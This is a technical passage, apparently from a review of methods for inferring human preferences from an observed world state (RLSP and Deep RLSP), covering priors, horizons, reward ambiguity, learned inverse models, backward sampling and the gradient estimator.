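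The slope is −0.5 if Alice certainly had the choice ($q = 1$) and zero if she certainly did not ($q = 0$). It is −0.17 at $q = 0.5$ and about −0.03 at $q = 0.1$. A uniform prior moves $q$ away from both extremes, lowering it in the ordinary room, where many possible starting points give Alice no occasion to pass the vase, and raising it in the far-away room.

Most of the other changes are small. The apple weight shrinks because the basket may already have held an apple or two. The battery weight becomes slightly less negative because a battery may have been missing from the start. The weight on broken trains becomes slightly more negative, perhaps because Alice would have had more chances to step on the train if she started near the track. The mistaken carpet weight falls to almost zero. The robot still behaves well in every world.

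Surprisingly, the robot does better with a uniform prior over starting states than when it is given the actual one. Shah and colleagues explain that a known start leaves only a few consistent trajectories, which RLSP then overfits, while a uniform prior adds variety. That explanation fits the carpets but is less convincing for the far-away vase. Alice never went near that vase, so its being intact is no evidence about her preferences, and a weight near zero is the correct inference. The uniform prior gives the better result because it allows for chances to break the vase that she did not have. It would also lead the robot to protect a fragile object in the same corner that Alice did not want.

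### How long she acted

The horizon $T$ is another guess. Shah and colleagues varied the $T$ that RLSP assumes while keeping Alice's actual behavior the same. They used the uniform prior because, when the starting state is known, a wrong $T$ often makes the observed state impossible.

If the assumed $T$ is too short, performance falls because one or two actions could have served many goals, which leaves the reward uncertain. If $T$ is too long, inferences about what *not* to do remain accurate or even improve, because a vase that has survived 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that has survived ten. Inferences about tasks get worse, because two apples are a good harvest for a short period but a very poor one for 100 steps, when Alice could have picked many more.

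The reward inferred from a single state can depend heavily on how long Alice is assumed to have been acting. Suppose her basket holds two apples and each takes five steps to pick. As a crude model, treat each five-step period as a separate Boltzmann-rational choice in which picking an apple is worth $\theta$ more than not picking one. If Alice acted for ten steps, she used every opportunity, and the likelihood is highest at the largest $\theta$ that the prior permits. If she acted for 20 steps, she used half of her opportunities, so the best estimate is $\theta = 0$. If she acted for 100 steps, the best estimate is $\theta = \ln(2/18)$, or about −2.2, which would mean that she avoids picking apples.

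RLSP also does worse in the battery world when the assumed horizon $T$ is long. If Alice had been acting for 100 steps, the only past that fits has her waiting until the 98th to put the battery in the train, and hardly any reward function makes that likely. Even then, the robot does about as well as with the specified reward alone, so in these tests a wrong $T$ removes the benefit of RLSP but does no further harm.

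Shah and colleagues doubt that this robustness will carry over to real homes, where people make long plans with many parts. If $T$ covers only part of such a plan, the inferred reward may be bad. The model of Alice makes this worse because it assumes she plans only up to the moment when the robot looks. Suppose the robot arrives an hour before she bakes a cake and finds flour and eggs on the counter. The baking happens after the model's last step, so under the model, the only explanation for her effort in fetching the ingredients is that she likes having them on the counter.

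### Rewards that fit equally well

RLSP succeeds in the battery world even though the observed state is ambiguous. The way to use up a battery in that world is to put it in the train, so Alice would behave almost the same way whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries. RLSP infers that she wants both. This error is harmless there because the robot has the same options as Alice. But if the room also had a trash can, the same reward weights would give the robot a reason to throw the spare battery away.

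The ambiguity would be much worse with unrestricted rewards. Suppose the degenerate reward gives $w$ points in $s_0$ and none in any other state. In a deterministic world where Alice can reach $s_0$ in time and stay there, the probability that she is in $s_0$ approaches one as $w$ grows. No reasonable reward can fit better than that, so maximum likelihood alone would give no reason to choose one. The hand-chosen features exclude the degenerate reward because they do not single out one state, although the tendency to favor $s_0$ remains.

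Even when the reward is defined by features, a single observed state does not fully determine the weights $\theta$. For any weights, the model gives that state a single likelihood, $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$. With 12 weights, the combinations that give the same likelihood generally form an 11-dimensional surface, and only the prior distinguishes between them.

Even a complete record of Alice's choices would leave some ambiguity. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

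$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big] - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. Alice gains $\Phi$ when she enters a state and loses the same amount when she leaves. If $\Phi$ is zero after the last step, these changes cancel on average over any trajectory except for $-\Phi(s_{-T})$, which depends only on where she started. Her choices therefore stay the same, so no record of them can distinguish $r'$ from $r$.

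According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only such ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models if the dynamics and the discount factor are fixed. A more definite answer requires restricting the form of the reward or fixing the potential by convention. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behavior also leaves the reward undetermined in places the person never goes, which very nearly describes the corner with the far-away vase.

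These theorems assume an observer who knows the person's behavior perfectly, so they set an upper limit on what RLSP could learn. RLSP avoids much of the shaping problem because its rewards depend only on a few features of the state, while a shaped reward usually depends on the action too.

Observing an agent under different dynamics can distinguish rewards that a single environment cannot. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) studies a leader who repeatedly changes a follower's environment and can observe only the follower's trajectories. The leader needs the follower's reward to predict its response to the next change, but shaping makes that prediction wrong by an arbitrary amount. The paper proves that for linear rewards the error cancels when the leader combines estimates from sufficiently diverse dynamics,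 and the reward is then known up to a constant. In the battery world, the equivalent would be to look again after Alice has had a trash can for a week. If the spare battery is still there, she probably never wanted to get rid of it.

The ambiguity matters more if the robot's abilities differ from Alice's, because rewards that predict the same behavior from her can then lead to different behavior from the robot. Experiments have hardly tested this. Lindner and colleagues note that the "human" and the "robot" in their tests were the same simulated body, so the robot could use the inferred policy directly. A household robot could not, because its body would differ from the human's.

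### When the premise fails

All of this assumes that one person arranged the state to suit her wishes, but Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose cleaning would take an hour, and an hour of work is worth five points to him. The mess then suggests that a clean room is worth less than about five points to him, but it is poor evidence for whether the value is four, one or zero. A robot that can clean without using Bob's time needs to know this, because cleaning would please him a lot if the value is four and not at all if it is zero. Lindner and colleagues accept this limitation and hope that the observed state will still reduce the supervision required.

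If the robot's model leaves out Bob's workload, the inference is worse, because he appears to have had a free hour and chosen not to clean. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, explains more generally that when a model omits part of the state, the learned reward can encode the person's beliefs and constraints.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the data do not include blood pressure. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, B may appear better and the doctors may appear wrong a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and look for the smallest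 adjustment to the reward for each patient that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. The size of the adjustment indicates how much information may be missing.

One test of this method used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all the recorded features, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjusted rewards matched 89%. The average adjustment was 5.6 with all the features and 13.7 when time was the only feature. The better match is unsurprising, since enough adjustment can explain any sequence of actions, but the adjustments shrank as relevant features were added, which supports the proposed interpretation of the adjustments.

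The method works because different actions in what looks like the same situation show that something is missing from the records. A single observed state does not allow this comparison. RLSP can nearly always find reward weights that fit one state, such as a messy room, reasonably well, so a good fit does not show that the model has left nothing out.

Rooms with several occupants raise another problem. Suppose one flatmate likes the heating at 17 degrees, another likes it at 23, and they settle on 20. A model with a single Alice will infer a person who wants 20 degrees, though neither of them does. The error starts to matter when one of them goes away for a week, because the robot will keep the room at 20 instead of the temperature the other prefers. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the constraints people impose on each other, and they expect such settings to need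 new algorithms.

RLSP can miss preferences for things that people did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but which is there regardless of what they do. They say this matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable systems. Carbon dioxide could mislead the algorithm further, for the same reason as the batteries. People burn fuel to keep warm, and if the features included the gas but not the warmth, RLSP would naturally infer that people want more carbon dioxide.

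### Adding an instruction to the inferred reward

An inferred reward mostly favors leaving things as they are, but people usually give a robot instructions because they want something changed, so the inferred and specified rewards will conflict even if the inference is good. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room, where the inferred reward will not encourage cleaning, though the specified reward might. They would rather have the robot ask Alice, and used a weighted sum of the two rewards as a simple heuristic to demonstrate the algorithm.

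The outcome depends heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose the robot has the weight of −1.16 that the previous section derived for a vase still intact after ten steps, and earns $\lambda$ points for each step at the purple door. Walking through the vase gets it there two steps sooner but leaves a broken vase in the next ten states. It gains $2\lambda$ and loses 11.6, so it breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is above 5.8. This threshold also depends on the prior. For a vase that has survived a single step, the weights derived earlier give a threshold of 2 with a prior standard deviation of 1 and 17 with a standard deviation of 10. Shah and colleagues could tune $\lambda$ in the gridworlds because they knew the true reward, which nobody knows in a real home.

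*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* also tests putting the instruction into the prior, as an alternative to summing the inferred and specified rewards. RLSP then starts from a Gaussian centered on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead of zero, and the robot uses the resulting weights directly. This method looks more principled than the sum, but its prior treats Alice's past wishes as probably close to her instruction. She gave the instruction to change a state that she had already arranged to her liking, so the two should differ in a predictable way. In the vase, train and battery worlds, the two methods performed very similarly, with slight evidence that the sum was more robust. The sum also works when the inferred and specified rewards use different features.

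If a robot adds the whole inferred reward to its instructions, it also takes on Alice's own tasks. A robot that has learned to harvest apples may keep harvesting when she has asked for something else, and Shah and colleagues are unsure whether learning such tasks is desirable. They suggest splitting the inferred reward into a task part, such as going to the black door, and a frame part for standing conditions, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then add only the frame part to its instructions.

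One state from one person gives little basis for separating the person's task from their general preferences, because both helped to produce it. Observing several people could make this easier, since their tasks differ but most of them want vases left intact. Observing one person whose tasks change over time would help in a similar way. Shah and colleagues left both ideas for future work.

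## Sampling the past with learned inverse models

In environments too large to sum over all pasts exactly, such as simulated robotics, the learner has to estimate the gradient from sampled trajectories. This requires a way to sample from $p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)$, the distribution of pasts that lead to the observed state $s_0$ if Alice acts on the current reward estimate $\theta$.

### Running forwards and keeping the matches

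The obvious way to sample past trajectories is rejection sampling. A program picks a plausible starting state, simulates Alice for $T$ steps, and keeps the trajectory only if it ends in $s_0$. The trajectories it keeps have exactly the right distribution, but it may discard a great many. In the vase example with $\theta = 0$ and $T = 10$, only one simulated run in 1,024 ends with the vase intact. Deep RLSP averages each gradient over 200 simulated pasts, which would take about 205,000 runs to collect by rejection sampling.

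Sampling wastes the most rollouts when the reward estimate is poor. At $\theta = -1.16$, the estimate derived earlier for a vase that survived ten steps, about 55% of rollouts end with the vase intact. A learner that starts with no information about Alice's preferences therefore has to do most of its sampling at the beginning.

Forward simulations are less likely to reproduce the observed state in larger worlds. Chandra and colleagues used a puzzle in which someone starts to spell a word with six letter blocks but has to leave the room before finishing. For some of the unfinished stacks, none of 1,000 forward simulations produced a match.

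In a continuous space, the probability of an exact match is zero. Accepting near matches helps little when a state has many parts. Suppose a robot's state consists of ten independent readings, and the rollouts spread evenly over the range of each. If a match must fall within the same tenth of the range on every reading, one rollout in ten billion will qualify.

### The backward factorization

Lindner and colleagues start from $s_0$ instead and simulate backwards, so that every trajectory ends in the right state. The chain rule of probability allows this, because it can split a joint distribution into factors in any order. Taking the most recent action first, then the state before it, and so on, gives

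$$p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, a_{-1} \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \dots, s_0, \theta)\; p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \dots, s_0, \theta).$$

These factors look unmanageable because each depends on everything that happened afterwards. The Markov property simplifies them. What happens after time $t+1$ depends on the past only through $s_{t+1}$, so for anyone who knows $s_{t+1}$, later events are no further evidence about what came before it. This leaves

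$$p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, a_{-1} \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; P_t^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta).$$

The inverse policy $\pi^{-1}$ gives the probability of each action that might have led to a state. The inverse environment dynamics $P^{-1}$ give the probability of each previous state, given that action and the state it led to. To sample a past, the program draws $a_{-1}$ from the inverse policy at $s_0$, draws $s_{-1}$ from the inverse dynamics, and repeats from $s_{-1}$ until it has gone back $T$ steps.

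The broken vase from the earlier worked example shows that this gives the right answer. With $T = 2$, $\theta = 0$ and a vase that started intact, three pasts are equally likely: break then leave, break then break, and leave then break. Alice's last action was "break" in two of the three, so the inverse policy gives it a probability of 2/3. If she chose "leave", the vase must already have been broken. If she chose "break", it was equally likely to have been intact or broken beforehand. The first action is then determined, because the starting state is known. Each past therefore comes up with probability 1/3, and the program discards no samples.

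The subscript $t$ on both models matters in this example. If a vase is broken after the action "break", the probability that it was already broken before the action is zero at the first step and 1/2 at the second.

In reinforcement learning, "inverse dynamics" usually means a model that predicts the action between two successive states. *BiTrajDiff* (2025), a method for generating training data, uses the term this way. The inverse environment dynamics model in Deep RLSP, by contrast, takes the action as an input and predicts the earlier state.

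### Training the two models

The learner must train these inverse models itself, but it can generate the training data by simulating forwards. Each simulated step contains a state, an action and the next state, and a neural network can learn to predict the earlier items from the later ones.

Lindner and colleagues train the inverse dynamics model once, before reward learning begins, on 1,000 rollouts of a policy that acts at random. The network has five layers of 1,024 units. It predicts the difference between the previous and current states, which worked better than predicting the previous state directly. *Recall Traces* (2018), an earlier method that also used a backward policy with a model of previous states, predicted the difference too, to keep training stable.

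Random rollouts are a poor source of data about skilled behavior. In the inverted pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and random pushes topple the pole too quickly for the network to learn what a balanced pole looks like. Lindner and colleagues therefore added rollouts from an expert policy that already balances the pole. This makes the pendulum a weaker test than the other tasks, because the inverse model trains on examples of the behavior that the method is supposed to infer.

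The inverse policy needs a different kind of network because several actions can lead to the same state. For example, a joint near its resting position may have been pushed there from either side. A network that predicts a single action would average the two pushes and predict no push, which may be the one action that could not have led to that state. The inverse policy is therefore a mixture density network, which outputs a probability distribution made of five Gaussians, each with a fixed variance of 0.05. The network has three layers of 512 units.

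The inverse policy also has to change with the reward estimate, because a new $\theta$ changes the forward policy and therefore the actions that best explain a given state. After each update of the forward policy, Lindner and colleagues take stored states, let the new policy choose an action in each, and simulate the result. The inverse policy then trains on these examples.

They also tried updating the inverse dynamics and the feature function together during reward learning. This did not help, and in some cases performance fell considerably. They attribute the fall to the features changing too much and the other networks forgetting what they had learned. The final algorithm leaves the inverse dynamics and the feature function unchanged after the initial training.

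### An inverse model depends on who was acting

The forward dynamics of a room are the same whoever lives there. "Break" breaks an intact vase for a careful person and a careless one alike. The inverse dynamics are different, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$P^{-1}(s \mid a, s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\; p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{\tilde s} P(s' \mid \tilde s, a)\; p(\tilde s \mid a)}.$$

Here $p(s \mid a)$ is how often the world was in state $s$ when someone took action $a$. A network learns these frequencies from its training examples.

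Suppose the action was "break" and the vase is now broken. The vase would be broken after this action whether or not it was intact before, so $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is 1 in either case and cancels, leaving only the frequency of each state in the training data. If the data come from a random policy and 90% of the states in them contain a broken vase, the model will infer with probability 0.9 that the vase was already broken. If 90% contain an intact vase, it will infer with the same probability that Alice has just broken it, even though the physics is the same. Both models would infer that a vase that is intact now was also intact before, because nothing in this room can repair a broken one.

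The right frequencies depend on how Alice has behaved since the start. If she starts with an intact vase and acts at random, the chance that it is broken just before her last action is 1/2 for $T = 2$ and 99.8% for $T = 10$. RLSP computes these probabilities exactly in its forward pass. A network trained on miscellaneous rollouts learns only the average frequencies in its data.

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies the same question in order to trace bad outcomes in simulated tests of AI agents back to their causes. It proves that a world model can run backwards step by step, for any given sequence of actions, only if the other actions reveal nothing more about the previous state once the next state and the latest action are known. The vase room fails this condition. If Alice chose "break" twice in a row, the vase was certainly broken before the second time, whatever the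 average frequencies are. Deep RLSP avoids this problem in principle because it samples the earlier actions instead of taking them as given, and a model that includes the policy can always run in reverse. But the reverse model must then match the frequencies under that policy, and Deep RLSP learns its inverse dynamics from random rollouts, which have different frequencies.

This mismatch probably did little harm in the robot experiments. If the action and its result determine the previous state, the factor $P(s' \mid s, a)$ rules out every other state and the frequencies do not affect the inverse dynamics. Lindner and colleagues describe the inverse dynamics of their simulated robots as almost deterministic, and replacing the network with one that outputs a distribution did not improve the results. The frequencies still affect the inverse policy, which has to choose among actions that could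 all have led to the same state. The mismatch matters more for household objects than for robot joints, because breaking, spilling, mixing and throwing things away all turn many different earlier states into similar later ones. In those cases, the inferred earlier state depends heavily on the training data.

### Forgetting where Alice started

Lindner and colleagues show why the starting state matters with an example in which Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport. If she started in New York, the inverse policy should predict a different flight than if she started in Tokyo. To achieve this, they would have to train both inverse models only on trajectories that begin at a plausible starting state and last exactly $T$ steps. They train on varied data instead, which loses the information about the starting state.

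Learned inverse models have several advantages. They can be trained on the same kinds of states they will later be applied to, and the method works even when the distribution of starting states is unknown. In exact RLSP, the horizon represents how long Alice acted, and the results can be quite sensitive to it. Deep RLSP instead looks back a certain number of steps from $s_0$, without assuming that anything special happened at the start of that period.

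Learned inverse models can produce a degenerate solution in which the world was always as it is now. Suppose the robot finds two apples in Alice's basket. If it knows that the basket was empty at the start, every simulated past has to include some picking. Without that knowledge, the inverse models may produce a past in which Alice has been standing beside two apples all along, and a forward policy that does nothing would match this past perfectly. The gradient depends on the difference between simulated pasts and the forward policy's behavior, so it would be zero, and the robot would learn nothing about apples.

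Lindner and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem, although they did not encounter it themselves. They drew a sample from the distribution of starting states and used cosine similarity to compare it with the earliest state of each simulated past. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They gave pasts with a higher similarity more weight in the gradient.

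The gridworld results were identical with and without the weighting. On the simulated robots, some scores rose with the weighting and others fell. For a cheetah running forwards, with 50 observed states, the average true reward rose from 6,078 to 7,657. For a hopping robot with ten observed states, it fell from 2,998 to 1,544. On the pendulum, it rose from 335 to 667 with ten states and fell from 339 to 5 with fifty. Each figure is an average of three runs, and a perfect pendulum run scores 1,000. The pendulum averages and their standard errors are therefore what one would expect if one run in three succeeded without the weighting, while with it two succeeded with ten states and none with fifty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the weighting makes little difference in these environments, but three runs are too few to detect a moderate effect in either direction.

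Cosine similarity is also a crude approximation of the correct weight. If the inverse models are accurate for some distribution $q$ of earliest states, and the true distribution of starting states is $p_{-T}$, then a simulated past should have a weight proportional to $p_{-T}(s_{-T})/q(s_{-T})$, which is zero if Alice could not have started in $s_{-T}$. But two states can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even if Alice could have started in only one of them, so the heuristic would barely distinguish them.

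### Errors that grow with each step back

A learned inverse model makes a small error at every step, and its output is the input for the next step. If each step enlarges the existing error by 20% and adds one unit of new error, the total error is about 26 units after ten steps and about 1,180 after thirty.

Physics can make errors more likely to grow when a model predicts backward in time. Friction and damping make different motions converge, so a robot at rest looks the same however fast it was moving before. Small errors therefore shrink going forward but grow going backward, because a tiny difference in the final state corresponds to a large difference in the earlier one. Chandra and colleagues call backward physical simulation challenging and often ill-posed, meaning the equations may have no unique or stable solution.

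Lindner and colleagues add a little random noise to the inputs and targets of the inverse dynamics network during training, so that it learns to tolerate slightly wrong inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 after the inputs are rescaled to unit variance. They also clip the network's outputs to the range of values in the training data, which prevents a simulated joint from reaching an absurd speed. A combination of individually normal readings may still be impossible.

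The most important precaution is a curriculum that lengthens the horizon gradually. Training starts with a simulated past of one step ($T = 1$). The horizon grows by one whenever the gradient becomes small enough, or after ten gradient steps at the latest, until it reaches ten. By the time the inverse models have to go back ten steps, the reward and the forward policy already fit the shorter pasts. Lindner and colleagues found this crucial for performance. They explain that short trajectories are much easier to make consistent than long ones, whose gradients probably have much higher variance. The curriculum depends on having given up the starting state, since exact RLSP with $T = 1$ would assume that Alice had acted only once.

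The policies are also trained on simulated trajectories, so the errors could spread to them. Before storing a simulated transition, Lindner and colleagues therefore set the simulator to the transition's earlier state, execute its action, and replace the predicted result with the simulator's. This relabeling keeps incorrect dynamics out of the stored data, but it does not correct the simulated past, and the gradient still uses the features the network predicted. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned forward model, the resulting rewards and policies did not transfer to the actual environment.

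Even with these precautions, the simulated trajectories looked reasonable only for up to about ten steps. Errors were much larger beyond that, and horizons of up to 30 steps gave worse results. The short horizon limits what the method can infer, because an action whose purpose becomes clear only 50 steps later lies outside the simulated past. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the short horizon also explains why a cheetah that had learned to balance on one leg sometimes fell over.

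### Weighting the samples instead of training an inverse

Chandra and colleagues also sample backwards, but with a method borrowed from computer graphics. A program that renders a scene has to find the paths light takes from the lamps to the camera. Most rays from a lamp never reach the camera, so the program traces rays backwards from the camera. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues trace a person's path back from where the observer sees that person.

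In a discrete world, the estimators need no trained inverse model because a program can list the possible previous states. The program samples one using any convenient rule that favors likely moves, then weights it to correct for how often the rule picks it. Suppose a person would step onto the observed square with probability 0.8 from the square on its left and 0.2 from the square on its right. If the program picks each square half the time, it gives the left one a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the right one a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which makes the weighted average correct.

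A similar correction removes the need for a fixed horizon. At each step back, the program ends the path with a small probability, and it gives paths that continue a slightly larger weight to make up for those that ended. Paths can therefore have any length, and the estimate stays unbiased. When a path ends, the program multiplies its weight by the probability that the person started there, so the estimate fully accounts for the starting state. If there are few possible starting places, such as the red houses in a city, the program also simulates some paths forwards from them and joins them to the backward paths where they meet.

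Chandra and colleagues needed only ten samples for each possible goal, and they describe their method as up to 30,000 times as efficient as the rejection sampling of Lopez-Brau and colleagues, but their direct comparison shows a smaller advantage. The table gives each method's average error with ten samples per goal. To make the methods comparable, every error is measured against the results of the backward method with 1,000 samples. An error of 0 means that the goals have the same probabilities in both results, and 1 means that the probabilities don't overlap.

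| Puzzle | Rejection sampling | Backward sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two possible entrances | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, any starting square | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Doors and keys, no key in hand | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Letter blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

Monte Carlo error usually shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so rejection sampling would need only about six times as many samples to match the backward method in the easiest grid. The backward method's advantage matters more in the harder puzzles, where rejection sampling with ten samples often returns nothing.

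Chandra and colleagues compared the method with human judgment by showing snapshots from the grid, the doors-and-keys puzzle and the letter blocks to 200 participants per experiment. The method's answers correlated strongly with the participants' in all three. This supports the method as a model of how people interpret a scene, which was its purpose, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct, because people can guess wrong.

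The method mostly infers very simple rewards. It assumes that the person wants to reach one of a few goals, and it estimates the probability of the snapshot for each goal. In one demonstration, it infers a slightly more complex reward, a student's ranking of three cuisines, from a single snapshot of the student walking past a wall between two food trucks. Evaluating every goal would be impossible with a dozen continuous reward weights. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling the goals too, by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which remains valid with their probability estimates because those estimates are unbiased.

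In their only continuous example, a pole balanced on a cart, they had to train a neural network to reverse the physics, much as Lindner and colleagues did. The controller was already known and the task was to infer how fast the cart and pole were moving, so the example doesn't show that weighted sampling can recover a reward in a continuous world. Exact weights would also be hard to use in Deep RLSP. In a deterministic simulator, a predicted past with even a tiny error could not have happened, so its correct weight would be zero.

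### Backward policies in generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in small steps, such as painting an image one pixel at a time. It learns to produce finished objects with probability proportional to a reward. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) describes a GFlowNet's forward policy, which constructs the object, and its backward policy, which takes it apart. Usually the reward is known, and the backward policy only helps with training.

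*Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang, Malkin and colleagues, 2022) uses the backward policy to learn the reward from finished objects. The procedure closely resembles Deep RLSP. It takes an image from the data, erases $K$ pixels with the backward policy and paints $K$ new ones with the forward policy. It then updates the reward to favor the original image over the repainted one, and trains the GFlowNet on the new reward. In some experiments $K$ grows from one pixel to the whole image, like the horizon in Deep RLSP. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) had already outlined alternating between updating the reward from data and updating the sampler. The software library *gfnx* (2025) includes the back-and-forth procedure.

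Inverting the steps is much easier here than in Alice's room. Erasing a pixel has only one result, so there are no inverse dynamics to learn. The backward policy can pick a painted pixel at random, because for any fixed backward policy some forward policy produces the finished images with the right probabilities. Nobody painted these images pixel by pixel, so there is no true order to recover. But Alice either broke the vase or found it broken, and an inverse model that gets this wrong gives the wrong evidence about her reward.

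Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. From 2,000 sampled grids, it recovered the interactions among 100 spins almost perfectly. But they generated every comparison grid in this experiment from scratch, without using backward trajectories, so the result is not evidence for sampling backwards. They did use backward trajectories on seven sets of 32-bit strings, where the learned model fitted new data better than the competing methods in nearly every case.

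The reward in these experiments depends only on the finished object. The experiments don't model a person planning how to make the object, or the effort of making it. Learning the reward also requires many observations, because a single image would lead to the degenerate reward described earlier.

*Beyond the Proxy* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects inverse reinforcement learning and backward policies more directly. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to complete construction sequences to infer a reward for each step. The paper proves that, with a suitable normalization, the inferred reward of a step is the logarithm of the backward policy's probability of undoing it. If the inferred rewards are off by at most 0.1, the recovered backward policy differs from the true one by at most 0.11 in total variation, the measure of error in the table above. However, the data include the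 rewards of the finished objects, and the inferred step rewards only help the GFlowNet decide where to search, so this is a different problem from recovering an unknown preference from final states.

### Backward models that start from a known reward

Most other work with backward models uses them to learn a task faster when its reward is already known. *Recall Traces* picks high-value states, simulates plausible ways of reaching them, and trains the policy to imitate those trajectories. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies this as a way to determine which earlier actions deserve credit for a success. The models have the same form as those in Deep RLSP, but *Recall Traces* uses a known reward to choose the final state, while Deep RLSP has to infer the reward from the final state.

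*BiTrajDiff* generates the states before and after a recorded one with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data. A second network then fills in the action between each pair of states. Diffusion models usually generate a whole stretch of a trajectory together, which might reduce the errors that build up when a network goes back one step at a time. But a third network, trained on labeled examples, adds the rewards, so the method would need a new source of rewards before it could serve the purpose of Deep RLSP.

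*Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control method, uses backward prediction only during training and plans with the forward model alone. The network learns to pick the right earlier state from a batch of candidates, given a later state and an action, and to identify the action between two states. This training gives its internal representation more structure. Success on one simulated manipulation benchmark rose from 57.7% to 80.7%. Because the backward part only learns to choose among candidates, a sampler of pasts would still need a way to generate states outside the batch.

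## The backward-minus-forward estimator and the term it drops

Once a learner can simulate pasts, it can average the exact gradient over a sample of them. Lindner and colleagues do this but leave out the transition correction, the part of the gradient that allows for luck. What remains is the backward-minus-forward estimator:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward from } s_0}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward from } s_{-T}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(\hat s_t)\Big].$$

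The states $s_t$ come from simulated pasts, and the states $\hat s_t$ come from running the current policy forwards from the first states of those pasts.

### One update

Each update starts with a forward policy and an inverse policy that fit the current weights. The program simulates 200 pasts from $s_0$, then runs the forward policy in the simulator for $T$ steps from the earliest state of each past. It averages the feature counts over the pasts and over the forward runs, subtracts the forward average from the backward one, and moves $\theta$ by 0.01 times the difference.

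Both sets begin in the same states so that the comparison separates what Alice did from what she found when she arrived. If a past begins with three dirty plates on the table, so does the forward run, and the difference depends only on what happens to the plates afterwards.

Suppose the robot finds an intact vase, but its current reward function gives broken vases a weight of $\theta = 1$. As in the earlier worked example, Alice can leave the vase or break it at each step, and $T = 2$. Nothing in this room repairs a vase, so it is intact throughout all 200 simulated pasts, and the backward average of broken states is 0. The forward policy breaks the vase at the first step in about 160 of 200 runs, breaks it at the second step in 29, and leaves it intact in 11, for an average of 1.74 broken states per run. The estimated gradient is 0 − 1.74, and the weight falls from 1 to about 0.983. After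 many such updates the weight becomes negative, and the forward policy starts leaving the vase intact. If the backward and forward runs cross the carpet equally often, the carpet weight does not change.

The update is zero when the two averages are equal, because then no feature distinguishes what probably happened from what the current policy would do. The simulated pasts in the backward set change with the reward, whereas the demonstrations in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning stay the same while the policy changes. If the robot finds the vase broken after two steps, the backward average is 1.67 broken states at $\theta = 0$ and the forward average is 1.25. At $\theta = 1$ both are higher, at 1.84 and 1.74, and the gap has shrunk from 0.42 to 0.10.

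In their blog post, Lindner and colleagues write that once the trajectories are consistent, the learned reward is likely to cause the observed state. This is true if the trajectories themselves match, but the update only requires their average feature counts to match. In the earlier example of the walks over carpet or tiles, both averages are zero at $\theta = 0$, but the forward policy fails to reach the door in a third of its runs.

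With several observed states, the program simulates pasts from each and averages the gradients. In the earlier example of ten rooms, the vase is intact in nine and broken in one after a single step. At the best weight, about −2.2, the forward policy breaks the vase 10% of the time. The nine rooms with intact vases each contribute a gradient of −0.1 and the tenth contributes 0.9, so the average is zero.

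If the learner also uses a prior, summing the gradients gives ten observations more influence relative to the prior than one observation has, but averaging them does not. For ten intact vases, each observed after one step, and a standard normal prior, the summed gradients lead to a weight of about −1.63. The averaged gradients lead to −0.40, the same as for a single vase. Dividing the prior's gradient by ten as well would return the weight to −1.63.

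### Zero in expectation, but over which trajectories?

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the transition correction: it is zero in expectation, and it is expensive to compute. For one step of a past, the correction is

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, F_{t+1}(s') - F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}),$$

the feature count to expect before chance decides the next state, minus the count to expect afterwards. If $s_{t+1}$ is a random draw from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, the average of the second part equals the first, and the correction is indeed zero in expectation. In a deterministic world it is zero for every single trajectory.

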